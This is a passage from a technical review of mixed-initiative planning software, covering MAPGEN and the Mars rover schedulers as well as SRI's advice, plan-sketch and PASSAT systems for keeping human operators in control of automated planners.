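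NASA wanted to send new commands every sol (Martian day) to its Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, this left 19.5 hours for all the work on the ground. Teams first studied the data from the previous sol. Scientists then requested observations, and the mission encouraged them to ask for more than the rover could do so that no time or energy was wasted. A specialist called the Tactical Activity Planner combined these requests with the engineers' needs and built a detailed plan. Scientists and mission specialists reviewed the plan at an approval meeting, and other staff turned the approved version into commands.

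The Tactical Activity Planner operated MAPGEN. The system combined APGEN, whose interface staff already knew, with EUROPA, a planning engine from NASA's Ames Research Center that maintained the temporal network. APGEN could not represent constraints between activities, so the developers also built a separate Constraint Editor. Operators used it to enter each sol's special requirements, such as taking several measurements of atmospheric haze at least 30 minutes apart.

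The network therefore held constraints from the mission's permanent model of the rover, the scientists' requests for that sol, and the planner's own decisions about order. For instance, a flight rule might forbid moving the arm while the rover drives, and the planner would satisfy it by scheduling one before the other.

MAPGEN was hierarchical only in a limited sense. It expanded each high-level activity into smaller ones with fixed relations in time, and did so constantly in the background, according to a draft of the same paper by Bresina and colleagues. Its operators chose which observations went into the plan and roughly when they happened, more than they chose between alternative methods. Their daily work included no decision like the one between a road convoy and a helicopter lift. MAPGEN's record is therefore evidence about how people work with a constraint checker, and only indirectly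 about how they choose methods.

### Moving one activity without upsetting the rest

When an operator dragged an activity, MAPGEN kept it within its feasible range and then adjusted whatever depended on it. The developers called this a constrained move. In the convoy example, suppose the plan has a departure at minute 30 and an arrival at minute 110. If the operator drags the departure to minute 50, the arrival can stay where it is, because the convoy can make the trip in an hour. If the operator drags the departure to minute 55, the arrival has to move to minute 115. The departure cannot move past minute 60, the end of its feasible range.

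There are usually many ways to make an invalid plan valid again, and MAPGEN chose one as close as possible to what the operator had before. It maintained a running record of where everything in the plan stood, called a reference schedule, and kept departures from it small. Bresina and colleagues call such minimal change the key to making automated help feel natural and unobtrusive. The operator's earlier choices stayed in place unless they broke a constraint or the operator revised them.

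But being close in time isn't always what the operator wants. In the first convoy move, the arrival time doesn't change because the drive shrinks from 80 minutes to 60, the fastest possible. An operator who had allowed the extra 20 minutes as a safety margin would lose it unless the network included it as a constraint.

A constrained move also kept the planner's decisions about order. If the planner had put the arm work before the drive, dragging the arm work later pushed the drive later too. To reverse the order, the operator used a "super-move", which suspended the ordering decisions until the operator let go of the activity. The planner then looked for a plan with the activity as near as possible to the chosen time. If it found none, it left the old plan unchanged.

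### Three levels of automation

Requests that were not yet in the plan waited in a holding area called the hopper. The operator could move them into the plan with three commands, each of which left a different amount to the software:

| Command | The operator decides | The software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Which requests fit, and when each happens |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | When each happens |
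| Place selected goals | One activity and its approximate time | The exact time, as close as it can get |

Because staff were waiting, the planner did not search every possibility. It limited the search effort for each activity according to the activity's priority, and rejected the activity if it reached that limit. A rejected activity might therefore have fitted into the plan.

"Plan all" produced plans that were near-optimal in the number of observations, but operators rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons. The plans had no intuitive structure, so the Tactical Activity Planner struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. The plans also often scored poorly on qualities missing from the model, such as a sensible pattern of energy use or ease of turning the plan into commands.

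Operators often used "plan selected goals" instead, adding a few requests at a time. The developers reported that doing this repeatedly led to much the same plan as "plan all". Working in stages also helped the operator understand each addition as it went in, and meant a complete plan was ready at almost any moment if time ran short.

The developers observed this in tests and during the mission, not in a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much each of the two reasons mattered. The distinction matters to designers because a richer model of what makes a plan good would have dealt with the missing qualities, but operators would still have had to defend a plan they had not built. The approval meeting made a person answerable for the whole plan, and building it in pieces made it easier for the operator to meet that duty.

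### Nogoods that nobody could read

If a request failed, MAPGEN could show the minimal nogood. Operators found this useful in the Constraint Editor, where the conflict was among constraints people had just entered. During plan building, only the developers used it, to debug the system. Nogoods at this stage could contain hundreds of constraints, far too many to work through under time pressure.

A nogood can be minimal and still be very long, because "minimal" only means that every member is needed for the contradiction. Bresina and colleagues trace the length to how people and software built the plan together. When the operator added an observation, MAPGEN started to enforce the observation's constraints, which often conflicted with ordering decisions the planner had made earlier. Many of these decisions concerned small steps deep inside larger activities. The negative cycle then ran through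 the steps of one activity, across an ordering decision, into the steps of another, and so on.

The convoy's three-part nogood is easy to understand because the operator knows about all three constraints. In MAPGEN, the operator would have recognised the length of a drive or the gap between two measurements, but would never have seen most of the planner's ordering decisions.

After the rovers were in operation, the developers looked for ways to shorten nogoods. First, they replaced all the small steps inside an activity with the activity's total duration whenever only the duration mattered. Then they merged each run of durations and scientists' constraints into a single item, which made the hidden ordering decisions stand out. Together, these changes shortened nogoods about tenfold on examples from the mission.

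A nogood of 300 constraints would still have about 30 items after this. The developers proposed going further by summarizing each long path through the planner's decisions in one statement about where the activities at its two ends stood. Such a summary may itself puzzle the operator, so they also wanted to let people expand an item to see what was behind it. They had worked mainly on the simplest case, in which a new activity conflicts with the plan before the software has tried any particular place for it.

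A failed request may also have several nogoods. The Constraint Editor showed the first one it found, waited for a fix, then showed the next. The developers considered starting with the easiest one to understand, or pointing out a constraint that several nogoods shared, so that one change could resolve them all. Both ideas require listing the nogoods, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

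### What the operators could not tell the planner

Active enforcement in MAPGEN required the plan to stay consistent, because EUROPA could not work out the consequences of changing a plan that contained violations. Operators therefore could not break a rule temporarily, though they sometimes wanted to. In the convoy example, an officer might want to add the 70-minute inspection, see what the rest of the evacuation would look like, and then ask for a later deadline. Under strict enforcement, the deadline has to change first. The MAPGEN team designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it. PASSAT, a military operations planner from the same period, let operators override constraints.

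MAPGEN's constraints were also all-or-nothing, so scientists could not use them to express preferences. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest spacing possible. A scientist could also require a measurement to happen between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as close to noon as possible. Operators could approximate these preferences by repeatedly tightening and loosening the constraints, but this took too long.

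Adding preferences means deciding how to weigh one person's against another's. One approach is to judge a plan by its least satisfied preference, so that no scientist does very badly. Another is to add up the satisfaction of all the preferences, which may sacrifice one scientist's wishes for the others'. Bresina and colleagues had efficient methods for both, under some assumptions about the form of the preferences, and were adding them to the system.

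Operators also wanted to protect part of a plan from automatic changes and to ask the software questions, such as what they would have to drop to let the rover drive further. MAPGEN lacked both features. The developers planned to extend earlier research on planners that take advice.

It is hard to establish how much MAPGEN helped. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues state in *MAPGEN* that the system let engineers build more complex plans, with more science, in less time than they otherwise could have, but they developed it, and the mission had no parallel team working without it. The system's continued use is firmer evidence that it helped. Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that staff still planned with MAPGEN each day after more than two years, on a mission that had far outlasted its design lifetime.

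### Scheduling for Perseverance

For the next rover, Curiosity, operators partly returned to planning by hand. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that Curiosity's planning software, MSLICE, included constraints and a "Plan Advisor" that its developers added in response to feedback from the Spirit and Opportunity mission, but that operators use the constraint features only occasionally. Staff made the schedule themselves and left generous margins. As a result, activities finished on average 28% sooner than predicted, according to Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, and the rover could not use the time it gained.

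Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, returned to automated scheduling. Its operators give each activity a range of allowed times and state which activities must come before others. A ground-based program called Copilot then finds a time for everything and adds supporting work, such as heating a motor before a drive or waking the computer.

Copilot uses a much simpler search than MAPGEN did. It places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. JPL chose this search because it wanted to run the same algorithm later on the rover, where the scheduler has several thousand times less computing power than a laptop. As a result, an activity may fail to fit even when moving a higher-priority one by a few minutes would make room for both. The operator then has to find the cause and change a constraint.

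A companion tool called Crosscheck helps with this. Agrawal and colleagues describe how it works:

1. It reruns the scheduler with only the higher-priority activities, halving the range each time, until it finds the earliest step at which the failed activity no longer fits.
2. At that step, it works out which times each type of constraint allows for the activity.
3. It looks for a type that allows no time at all, then for pairs of types with no time in common, then for sets of three, and stops at the smallest clash.
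4. If the activity does have possible times but still fails, it reports what went wrong at each one, such as a battery that would run too low.

Suppose a photograph must start by 11:30 and must follow a drive that Copilot has already scheduled to end at 11:40. The time range and the dependency can each be met alone, but no start time satisfies both. Crosscheck reports the conflicting pair, and the operator can either widen the photograph's time range or change the drive's constraints so that it ends sooner.

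In realistic plans, no smallest clash has had more than three members. These explanations are far shorter than MAPGEN's, partly because they leave more out. Crosscheck takes the positions of earlier activities as given, so it reports that the drive ends too late but not why the drive is there. A MAPGEN nogood included the whole chain of constraints. The short version is more useful to a person in a hurry, and anyone who needs the next link can click on the drive to see its constraints.

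Agrawal and colleagues write that MAPGEN, unlike Crosscheck, did not explicitly show why the planner had failed. This overstates the software's limits, because MAPGEN did have nogoods, but it matches the experience of operators, who could not use the nogoods while planning.

Energy problems are harder to explain because a single activity rarely causes a low battery. Crosscheck therefore lists everything that has used power up to the chosen moment, largest user first. In one example from the paper, two heating jobs that the scheduler had added by itself account for more than 90% of the energy listed, so an operator who looked only at the scientists' requests would have missed the main cause.

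The evidence that Crosscheck helps people comes from weekly test sessions with the science planners before landing. In most cases the planners could tell what to change from the short notes alone. Some of the vocabulary was unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and the developers expected new users to need further training. The developers did not compare users with and without the explanations.

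### Leaving the timing to the rover

Since 5 October 2023, a version of the same scheduler has run aboard Perseverance. Previously, staff sent a fixed timetable with margins for every delay. Now they send activities with allowed times, expected durations and dependencies, and the rover works out the timetable and revises it during the sol. If a drive ends early, the rover can start the next activity early or go back to sleep to save energy.

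The mission introduced this in stages. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first stage in which activities could stretch, shrink and shift but kept their order. Later the rover could also reorder activities within limits that operators set, and fit in optional activities when it had energy to spare. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that JPL's software imposed the early limits by automatically adding constraints to every plan, which preserved the order and restricted how far activities could shift. The team later removed these constraints. They had taken work to develop, but the team judged them worthwhile because they built trust. Getting agreement on the new process was often harder than writing the software.

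JPL told its scientists that they would still control the content of their activities and when the rover was allowed to carry them out, while the planner would only adjust the times. MAPGEN divided control similarly, but its operators saw the adjusted schedule and could change it before anyone sent it. On Perseverance, many adjustments happen after the last person has looked at the plan.

The results so far are good, though all the figures come from people who built or introduced the system. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those sols, 96% of optional activities ran successfully, which added about 7.7% to the activities operators had directly requested. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system up to early 2025, out of 159 for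 the whole mission, and none of them sent the mission back to fixed timetables for normal planning.

The effect on the operators' workload is less clear. When Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity landed, planning a sol took two teams a total of 16 hours. Waldram gives an average of 6.5 hours for Perseverance. But by 2020 a single team was planning for Curiosity in seven hours without an automatic scheduler, so experience and better procedures may explain much of the difference.

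Hazelrig and colleagues report that the planner surprises experienced operators, who expect it to make clever choices about heating and waking. About nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as the operator has allowed, even if waiting would save energy. The team trained operators to expect this and built a separate tool that adjusts the allowed times on the ground to save energy. Differences between the thermal and power models on the ground and on the rover also confused operators, because they could not see the margins that the software used. When an activity was likely to drop out of the schedule if heating took longer than planned, staff at first had to add an artificial activity by hand to make the rover wake and heat up earlier. The ground software now does this automatically.

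Some of what MAPGEN's operators asked for has reappeared. When operators group several observations into one activity, the software has to combine their allowed times. At first it kept only the times that suited every observation, but scientists found this too strict and accepted a looser rule that should work 99% of the time. Operators can also override the automatic time ranges by hand. They once did this to let a camera work during radio passes, when the automated rules were still a month or two behind a recent change.

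The onboard planner decides when a drive starts but not where it goes. Human planners normally set the waypoints, but *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a December 2025 drive for which Anthropic's language model Claude generated them.

Approving a plan has also changed, because nobody knows in advance exactly when each activity will happen. JPL first considered simulating every way a sol might unfold, but chose to simulate the most likely one because the allowed times, shared equipment and dependencies leave few possibilities in practice. After the sol, a tool uses the rover's data to rebuild the plan with the times when each activity actually ran, and staff use this record to plan the next sol.

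## Steering many choices at once with advice and plan sketches

Choosing methods one at a time, as in HICAP, works only for small plans, because most methods bring further choices of vehicle, unit, place and time. Wolverton (2004), in *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring*, warns that planners may overwhelm people by leaving these decisions to them. But people also resist full automation. Myers (2000), in *Domain Metatheories*, writes that they do so because many believe complex plans need human creativity and experience, and because they want to take part so that they understand the plan and the decisions behind it.

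Karen Myers and colleagues at SRI International developed two ways for an operator to settle many choices with a single statement. Advice is a standing instruction, such as "no helicopters near the city", that the planner applies wherever it is relevant. A plan sketch is a partial plan that the operator writes and the planner completes.

### The language of advice

*Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (Myers, 1996) introduced the Advisable Planner, a framework that focuses on strategic advice, which is advice about how to accomplish goals and actions. The software is a layer on top of SIPE-2, SRI's hierarchical planner.

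An operator who gives advice needs words that apply across the whole method library. If advice had to name methods, the operator would have to find every method that involves a helicopter and list them all. Myers therefore has the people who write the library add two kinds of label:

- A feature marks how a method differs from other methods for the same task. Methods for travelling between two places might have the feature Air, Land or Water.
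- A role marks what an object does within a method. An airline in one method and a cruise ship in another can both fill the role Carrier.

Role advice restricts which objects may fill a role. One of Myers's examples, from a travel planner, is "Stay in 3-star ensuite hotels while vacationing in Scotland." The role is Accommodation, and the advice applies to tasks that have the feature Vacation and take place in Scotland. Method advice restricts the approach, as in "Don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart." Either kind can require or prohibit something.

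### When a plan satisfies a piece of advice

Every piece of advice has a context, the kind of task it applies to. To find that context in a plan, Myers looks at wedges, where a wedge is a task together with everything below it in the tree. A wedge matches a description if its top task has the right features and the steps beneath it fill the roles as described. The natural test for method advice is then:

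- "Use A for C" holds if every wedge that matches C contains a wedge that matches A.
- "Don't use A for C" holds if no wedge that matches C contains a wedge that matches A.

For role advice, the test looks at the objects in the roles instead of at A.

A plan can pass these tests if the context in the advice never arises. If a traveller asks for a holiday anywhere in Britain, a trip to Wales satisfies the advice about Scottish hotels. An operator who wants the plan to include that context has to make it part of the task.

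The planner enforces advice during planning by adding constraints that steer it towards methods and values with compatible labels. It can easily enforce a prohibition by discarding an offending option as soon as it appears, but a requirement takes longer to settle because the method that satisfies it may be several levels further down the hierarchy.

Myers describes the 1996 algorithm as sound and complete, meaning that every plan it returns satisfies the advice and that it finds such a plan whenever the library allows one. This strict enforcement treats advice as hard constraints, so if no plan satisfies all of the advice, the operator gets no plan.

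### "No helicopters near the city"

In the hotel evacuation, an operator might want to forbid helicopters near the city because of a report of anti-aircraft missiles. The operator first has to say what "near" means, for example within five kilometres of the centre. There are then two ways to put the instruction, and they have different effects:

- As role advice: don't use a helicopter in the role Vehicle for any task within five kilometres of the centre.
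- As method advice: don't use a method with the feature Air for any task within five kilometres of the centre.

Suppose the library's authors have given the feature Air to both the helicopter lift and the drone survey, and people at a pickup site can leave by bus or helicopter.

| Option | Role advice | Method advice |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter lift from the hotel | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Collection from a pickup site by helicopter | Ruled out | Ruled out |
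| Drone survey of the route | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Foot patrol of the route | Allowed | Allowed |
| Road convoy | Allowed | Allowed |

Either version removes options at two levels of the tree. An operator who rejected the helicopter lift by hand would still have to watch for helicopters lower down, in the methods for collecting people from the pickup sites.

The difference between the two versions matters if only two hours of daylight remain and no guard teams are free for the pickup sites. With role advice, the planner can still send a convoy along a route that a drone has surveyed. Method advice also rules out the drone, which leaves no workable plan because the foot patrol takes three hours and nothing else can secure the route. The operator only wanted to keep helicopters out of missile range.

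Advice also depends on accurate labels. Myers acknowledges that adding them takes effort but argues that mistakes do little damage, because labels don't change which plans are legal. A missing label may lead to an unexpected plan or a failure to satisfy the advice. Myers adds that method authors could supply the labels as they write, by stating how each new method differs from others for the same task. But a missing label can be serious when the advice is a prohibition. If the helicopter lift had no label for the vehicle's role, the planner could send helicopters into the forbidden area while reporting that it had followed the advice.

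*JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers 2000), a report on an air campaign planning project, describes an editor that let operators write advice in a restricted subset of English instead of a formal notation. The grammar was written for one fictional conflict, so using the editor for another scenario required adapting its geography and extending the grammar.

According to the same report, the planner originally had to produce a whole new plan when the operator changed the advice, and the new plan might lose parts the operator liked. SRI then added a mechanism that makes the smallest set of changes needed to follow the new advice. For example, an operator could look at a plan, add "no drones near the city", and see only the affected parts change.

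Advice requires the operator to know what to ask for. Myers and Lee developed a method for operators who would rather see the range of possibilities first, which generates several deliberately different plans. It relies on a third kind of label, a measure, which ranks options on a quality such as comfort or affordability. For example, the software might favour cheap but uncomfortable options in one run and comfortable but expensive ones in another. These preferences only change the order in which the planner tries its options, so unlike strict advice, they never rule a plan out.

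### When pieces of advice conflict

Operators can easily give advice that no plan satisfies in full. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) compares two ways for a planner to respond. With soft enforcement, the planner favors choices that agree with the advice but disregards any advice that causes a conflict. With local maxima search, it tries subsets of the advice, using strict enforcement to test whether a plan can satisfy each one.

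Take the hotel again, with two hours of daylight, a working drone and no guard teams for the pickup sites. The operator gives three pieces of advice:

- H: no helicopters near the city
- D: no drones near the city
- G: no guards on the bridge

With soft enforcement, the planner starts at the top task and picks the convoy because it agrees with H and the helicopter lift doesn't. The planner then has to secure the route. The only method that fits into two hours is the drone survey, which involves flying a drone and posting guards on the bridge, so the planner disregards D and G. The finished plan satisfies one of the three pieces of advice.

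Strict enforcement on each subset gives a fuller picture:

| Advice enforced | Plan that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| H | Convoy with drone survey |
| D | Helicopter lift |
| G | Helicopter lift |
| H and D | None |
| H and G | None |
| D and G | Helicopter lift |
| H, D and G | None |

The helicopter lift satisfies two pieces of advice, the most that any plan can. Soft enforcement missed it because its first choice looked good at the time. A local search that starts with H alone can get stuck in the same place, because adding either D or G makes the problem unsolvable. H is then a local maximum, meaning a satisfiable set that cannot grow. With more time, the search can move to other subsets and find D and G together.

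Myers's experiments examined this tradeoff between computation time and satisfied advice. Soft enforcement produces plans quickly, but they are suboptimal, while the search finds better plans the longer it runs. The search is slow because the number of subsets of advice doubles with each new piece, and testing each subset can take as much work as making a plan.

Which response is better also depends on how much the operator cares about each piece of advice. The helicopter lift satisfies more pieces, but an operator who gave H because of a missile threat would much prefer the convoy. In that case it would help to show the conflict. The minimal nogoods are H with D and H with G, so the operator could see that keeping the helicopters away means giving up both of the other instructions.

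Later research on soft goals puts numbers on this kind of preference. A soft goal is one that the planner may leave unachieved, at a price. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define the utility of a plan as the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost:

utility = (value of achieved goals) − cost

The value of the achieved goals is the value of all the goals minus the value of the missed ones, so

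utility = (value of all goals) − (value of missed goals + cost)

The first term is the same for every plan, so the best plan has the lowest total of cost and missed value. A planner that looks for low-cost plans can find it if the value of each missed goal is added to the plan's cost. However, soft goals describe the state that a plan brings about, whereas advice concerns the means. All ninety civilians end up at the embassy whether or not they flew, so "no helicopters near the city" can be a soft goal only if the planner also records where helicopters have been.

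Researchers outside planning have used similar techniques. *Integration of Advice in an Action-Selection Architecture* (Carpenter, 2002) describes one of a robot soccer team's methods for handling conflicting advice as similar to soft enforcement.

### Completing a plan sketch

Advice suits an operator who wants to limit the plan, while one who already has part of it in mind can sketch that part. *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (Myers, 1997) presents a planner that accepts an outline with steps at several levels of detail, infers what the operator is trying to achieve, and fills in the rest. Myers implemented a prototype and applied it to crisis action planning.

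The planner first uses abduction, reasoning backwards from the sketched steps to goals that would explain them. It looks for tasks whose decompositions could contain those steps and forms candidate sets of goals. It then plans for those goals in the ordinary way, except that the finished plan has to contain the sketch.

For example, suppose the operator sketches two steps, "inspect each evacuee for weapons" and "post guards at the bridge". Posting guards is part of the drone survey, which is one way to secure a route, and securing a route is part of the convoy. Inspecting evacuees is part of boarding them, which is also part of the convoy. So a single goal, gathering the evacuees at the embassy, explains both steps. The planner can then add the drone flight, the buses, the seating and the drive.

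The sketch may have other explanations. If the library also has a task called "resupply the embassy by road", which secures the route in the same way, and if the helicopter lift also begins with a weapons inspection, the operator might be planning to fly the evacuees out and drive supplies in. Both explanations include every sketched step, so the sketch alone doesn't show which one the operator has in mind. A person would probably guess the first because it needs only one goal. Adding one more step, such as "send buses to the hotel", would settle the question.

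### Sketches with no legal completion

The 1997 planner assumed that at least one legal plan contained the sketch. People often break this assumption, by mistake or because the library doesn't include what they have in mind. *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) drops the assumption and deals with two kinds of problem. In one, the sketch fits a method whose preconditions fail, which the paper calls a violated applicability condition. In the other, the sketch contains an extraneous action, one that doesn't fit the plan the other steps suggest. The software points out the problems and possible repairs, and the operator decides which repairs to accept.

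Suppose that the operator sketches three steps for the evacuation:

1. Fly a drone along the road.
2. Send the embassy's launch to the hotel dock.
3. Drive the convoy to the embassy.

According to the planner's information, the drone is broken. No method in the library includes boats. The first and third steps both fit the convoy, so the planner can treat the convoy as the intended method and look at what prevents its use.

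| Step | Problem | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone along the road | Violated condition: the survey needs a working drone | Replace the survey with a foot patrol, if there is time; or keep it and disregard the condition |
| Send the launch to the hotel dock | Extraneous action: no method contains it | Delete it; or keep it as a task added by hand |
| Drive the convoy to the embassy | None | |

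How a problem in the sketch is repaired matters more than how it is labeled. The operator may have included the drone because a mechanic has just fixed it, in which case the sketch is fine and the planner's information is out of date. The launch may be left over from an earlier idea, or it may be the best idea in the sketch. The software cannot determine which, because it can establish only that the library contains no use for a boat.

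Sometimes it is also unclear which step is extraneous. If the operator sketches "secure the landing zone" and "drive the convoy to the embassy", the first step belongs to a helicopter lift and the second to a convoy, but the planner can apply only one of these methods to the task. Either step could be the extraneous one, so when the operator chooses how to repair the sketch, they also choose the method.

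### PASSAT

SRI combined methods, advice and sketches in PASSAT (Plan-Authoring System based on Sketches, Advice, and Templates), a system for planning special operations missions. In *PASSAT*, Myers, Tyson and colleagues (2002) describe how people build the plan and the software helps. The system's methods, called templates, include both standard procedures and past cases, as HICAP's library does.

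PASSAT's developers treated the templates as guidelines. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003) write in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT* that this flexibility is critical wherever nobody can supply a correct and complete template library. The operator can therefore apply a template to an open task, write its subtasks by hand, sketch a solution, or drop the task. The operator can also ask the software to expand tasks automatically. The option to drop tasks sets PASSAT apart from HICAP, whose developers insisted that every doctrinal task in an evacuation needs attention.

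When the operator applies a template, PASSAT does the following:

1. It matches the template to the task and fills in whatever the task already determines, such as the location.
2. It adds the template's subtasks and constraints to the plan.
3. It adds an entry to its agenda for each new subtask to expand, each constraint to check and each variable that still needs a value.
4. It checks the constraints, removes the entries for those that hold and flags those that fail.

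For a variable, such as the landing zone, PASSAT lists the values that satisfy every relevant constraint. The operator can pick one, mark some as unacceptable, or override a constraint by entering a value that isn't on the list. PASSAT then rechecks every constraint that the choice affects.

### Overriding a failed constraint

Unlike MAPGEN, PASSAT lets the operator override a failed constraint in a particular situation and carry on. Myers and colleagues give three reasons for doing this: the operator has more recent information than the software, the constraint is too strong for the situation, or the operator wants to explore a what-if scenario.

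These reasons have different consequences for the rest of the plan. Suppose that the convoy template requires an open road, and that PASSAT lists the road as closed:

- If the operator has just heard that the road is open, the constraint is satisfied and the planner's information is wrong. Disregarding the constraint fixes this one check, but any other part of the plan that relies on the road needs the correction too.
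- If the road is closed only to civilian traffic, the constraint is too strong. The plan is sound, and someone might want to rewrite the template so that the next operator doesn't face the same problem.
- If the operator wants to see what the evacuation would look like if the road were open, the plan is hypothetical, and someone has to return to the constraint before anyone carries it out.

SiN, HICAP's successor, handles the first case better because the operator's answer becomes a fact that the whole planner uses. Only PASSAT makes the other two easy to handle.

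PASSAT treats advice with similar flexibility. Examples from special operations are "Don't use more than 3 landing zones" and a rule that every landing zone must be less than a mile from the hostages. The first applies to the whole plan and is violated only by adding a fourth landing zone. PASSAT monitors the plan as it grows, whether a person or the software changes it. If a step would violate the advice, PASSAT notifies the operator and adds an entry to the agenda. The operator can then change the plan or drop the advice.

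### Deciding what to decide next

All this freedom leaves the operator with a long agenda. The operator can filter it by entry type and completion status, and sort it alphabetically or by type, priority or creation time. These options help the operator find an entry, but only sorting by priority helps in choosing one, and a person or program has to set the priorities.

Wolverton developed two ways for the software to order planning decisions, and implemented both in PASSAT. The commitment-based method starts with the decisions that eliminate the most later decisions. The experience-based method follows the order in which people made similar decisions in earlier planning sessions.

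The two methods can order the same choices differently. Suppose an operator planning the convoy still has to choose the buses and the escort unit. Each escort unit has its own commander, vehicles and radio channel, so choosing the unit settles three other questions, while choosing the buses settles none. The commitment-based method therefore puts the escort first. But if planners in the past have always started with the buses, perhaps because buses are hard to find and the number of seats determines everything else, the experience-based method puts the buses first.

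Ranking choices by how many other decisions they eliminate is a good way to shorten the agenda, and it needs no data from past sessions. However, it ignores how important each decision is, so a choice that settles five trivial details outranks one that settles a single vital question. Past sessions can reflect which decisions matter most without anyone having to write it down, but they also preserve bad habits and help little with a new kind of mission.

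There is little evidence on how well any of this works for operators. Myers and colleagues mention no trial with users in their 2003 description of PASSAT or in the summary of the project's final report, *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2004). In that summary, they attribute the limited adoption of AI planners largely to the lack of control they give their users. This is plausible, and PASSAT gives operators much more control than a planner that only returns finished plans. But nobody showed that people produced better plans, or produced them faster, with PASSAT than without it.

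### Policies for agents already at work

SRI also wanted operators to steer planning and plan execution. In the air campaign project, Myers proposed letting them give instructions such as "Delay all missions in Schanjok sector by 24 hours" and request several options that trade risk against resources. The work was scheduled for the project's third year, but the programme ended in December 1998, after about 20 months.

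*Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) applies part of this idea to software agents that act while an operator supervises them. The test case is a simulated disaster relief force in which each agent controls one truck or helicopter and can work on one task at a time. The operator can set how much an agent may decide without asking, and can give policies on how agents should do their work, such as "Use helicopters for survey tasks in sectors on the west coast".

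Each agent has its own library of methods, which Myers and Morley call plans. They assume that the library covers everything the agent needs to do, so the agent could work without guidance, and policies only adapt its behaviour to the operator's wishes. PASSAT's developers, by contrast, assumed that their templates were incomplete.

A policy consists of a context and a response. The context can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals and current activities. The response specifies features that the chosen method must or must not have, and may restrict how the agent fills roles. For the policy "Adopt medical emergency tasks that involve more than 5 people", the context is that the agent is responding to a new medical task that affects more than five people. The response is to use any method with the feature Adopt.

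An agent has three basic methods for responding to a new task:

| Method | Precondition | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | The vehicle is free | Adopt |
| Put the task in a queue | The vehicle is busy | Adopt, Delay |
| Ignore the task | None | Ignore |

At first, Myers and Morley used policies only as a filter. The agent removed every method that broke a relevant policy and chose from the rest. This fails in two situations. In what Myers and Morley call a plan selection conflict, two policies contradict each other, such as "use this method" and "don't use this method", so the filter may leave no methods. In a situated conflict, the method that a policy recommends is unavailable because of what the agent is already doing.

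Their example of a situated conflict is an emergency that arises while every vehicle is busy. They write that neither method for adopting the task is then available, but by their own definition the queue is meant for this case. The problem is clearer with a stricter policy, such as "start at once on any medical emergency that involves more than five people". A busy agent cannot start at once, so a filter removes every method it could use. The operator would presumably expect the agent to interrupt its current task.

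### Ranking the options and adding new ones

The solution has two parts. First, each policy gets a priority, and the agent scores each method instead of filtering it:

score = (priorities of the policies it satisfies) − (priorities of the policies it violates)

Second, the agent considers more options. If a method fails only because the vehicle is busy, the agent can combine it with a step that frees the vehicle by pausing or abandoning the current task. Myers and Morley call these combinations proactive plans.

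Suppose that an agent is surveying a flooded area when an emergency arises that affects eight people. The operator has given four policies, with these priorities:

- Adopt medical emergencies that involve more than five people (5).
- Don't make a medical emergency wait (4).
- Don't abandon a task under way (3).
- Don't pause a survey (2).

| Option | Policies violated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queue the emergency | Don't make it wait | 5 − 4 + 3 + 2 = 6 |
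| Ignore the emergency | Adopt it | −5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 4 |
| Pause the survey and respond | Don't pause a survey | 5 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 10 |
| Abandon the survey and respond | Don't abandon a task | 5 + 4 − 3 + 2 = 8 |

The agent pauses the survey. Without the proactive plans, it would have chosen between the first two rows and left eight people waiting.

In this example every option either satisfies or violates each policy, so an option's score equals the total of all the priorities, here 14, minus twice the priorities it violates. The agent therefore picks the option whose violated policies have the lowest total priority, and several minor policies can outweigh an important one. Suppose the operator added two more policies against pausing a survey, one to save fuel and one to keep the survey data consistent, each with priority 2. Pausing would then violate policies with a total priority of 6,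 and abandoning the survey would violate only 3, so the agent would abandon the survey, which the operator probably did not intend. An operator who never wants a policy overruled has to give it a higher priority than all the others combined.

Interrupting a task has drawbacks that the score doesn't include, so Myers and Morley add three checks. The agent doesn't interrupt a task that is nearly complete. The new task must have at least as high a priority as the current one, and at least one relevant policy must recommend the proactive plan.

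The agent must also leave the interrupted task in good order. A planner can backtrack because nothing has happened yet, but a truck can't undo picking up supplies. If it has to leave for an emergency, it might first take the supplies to a local depot for another agent to deliver. Myers and Morley wrote these clean-up steps by hand, which was feasible because each task in their simulation had fewer than five subtasks and the tasks didn't affect one another.

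They considered three ways to decide whether an interruption is worthwhile. A formula could weigh every factor, but it would have to compare things that have no common scale. The operator could decide each time, but in some domains conflicts might be frequent enough to bring back the burden that policies were meant to remove. They favoured policies about interruption itself, such as allowing it only when the new task has a higher priority and recovery is easy. The operator would decide any cases the policies didn't cover. Their system used the three fixed checks, which they intended to replace with such policies later. They report no trial with human supervisors, so it is unclear how well people can predict what agents will do under their policies.

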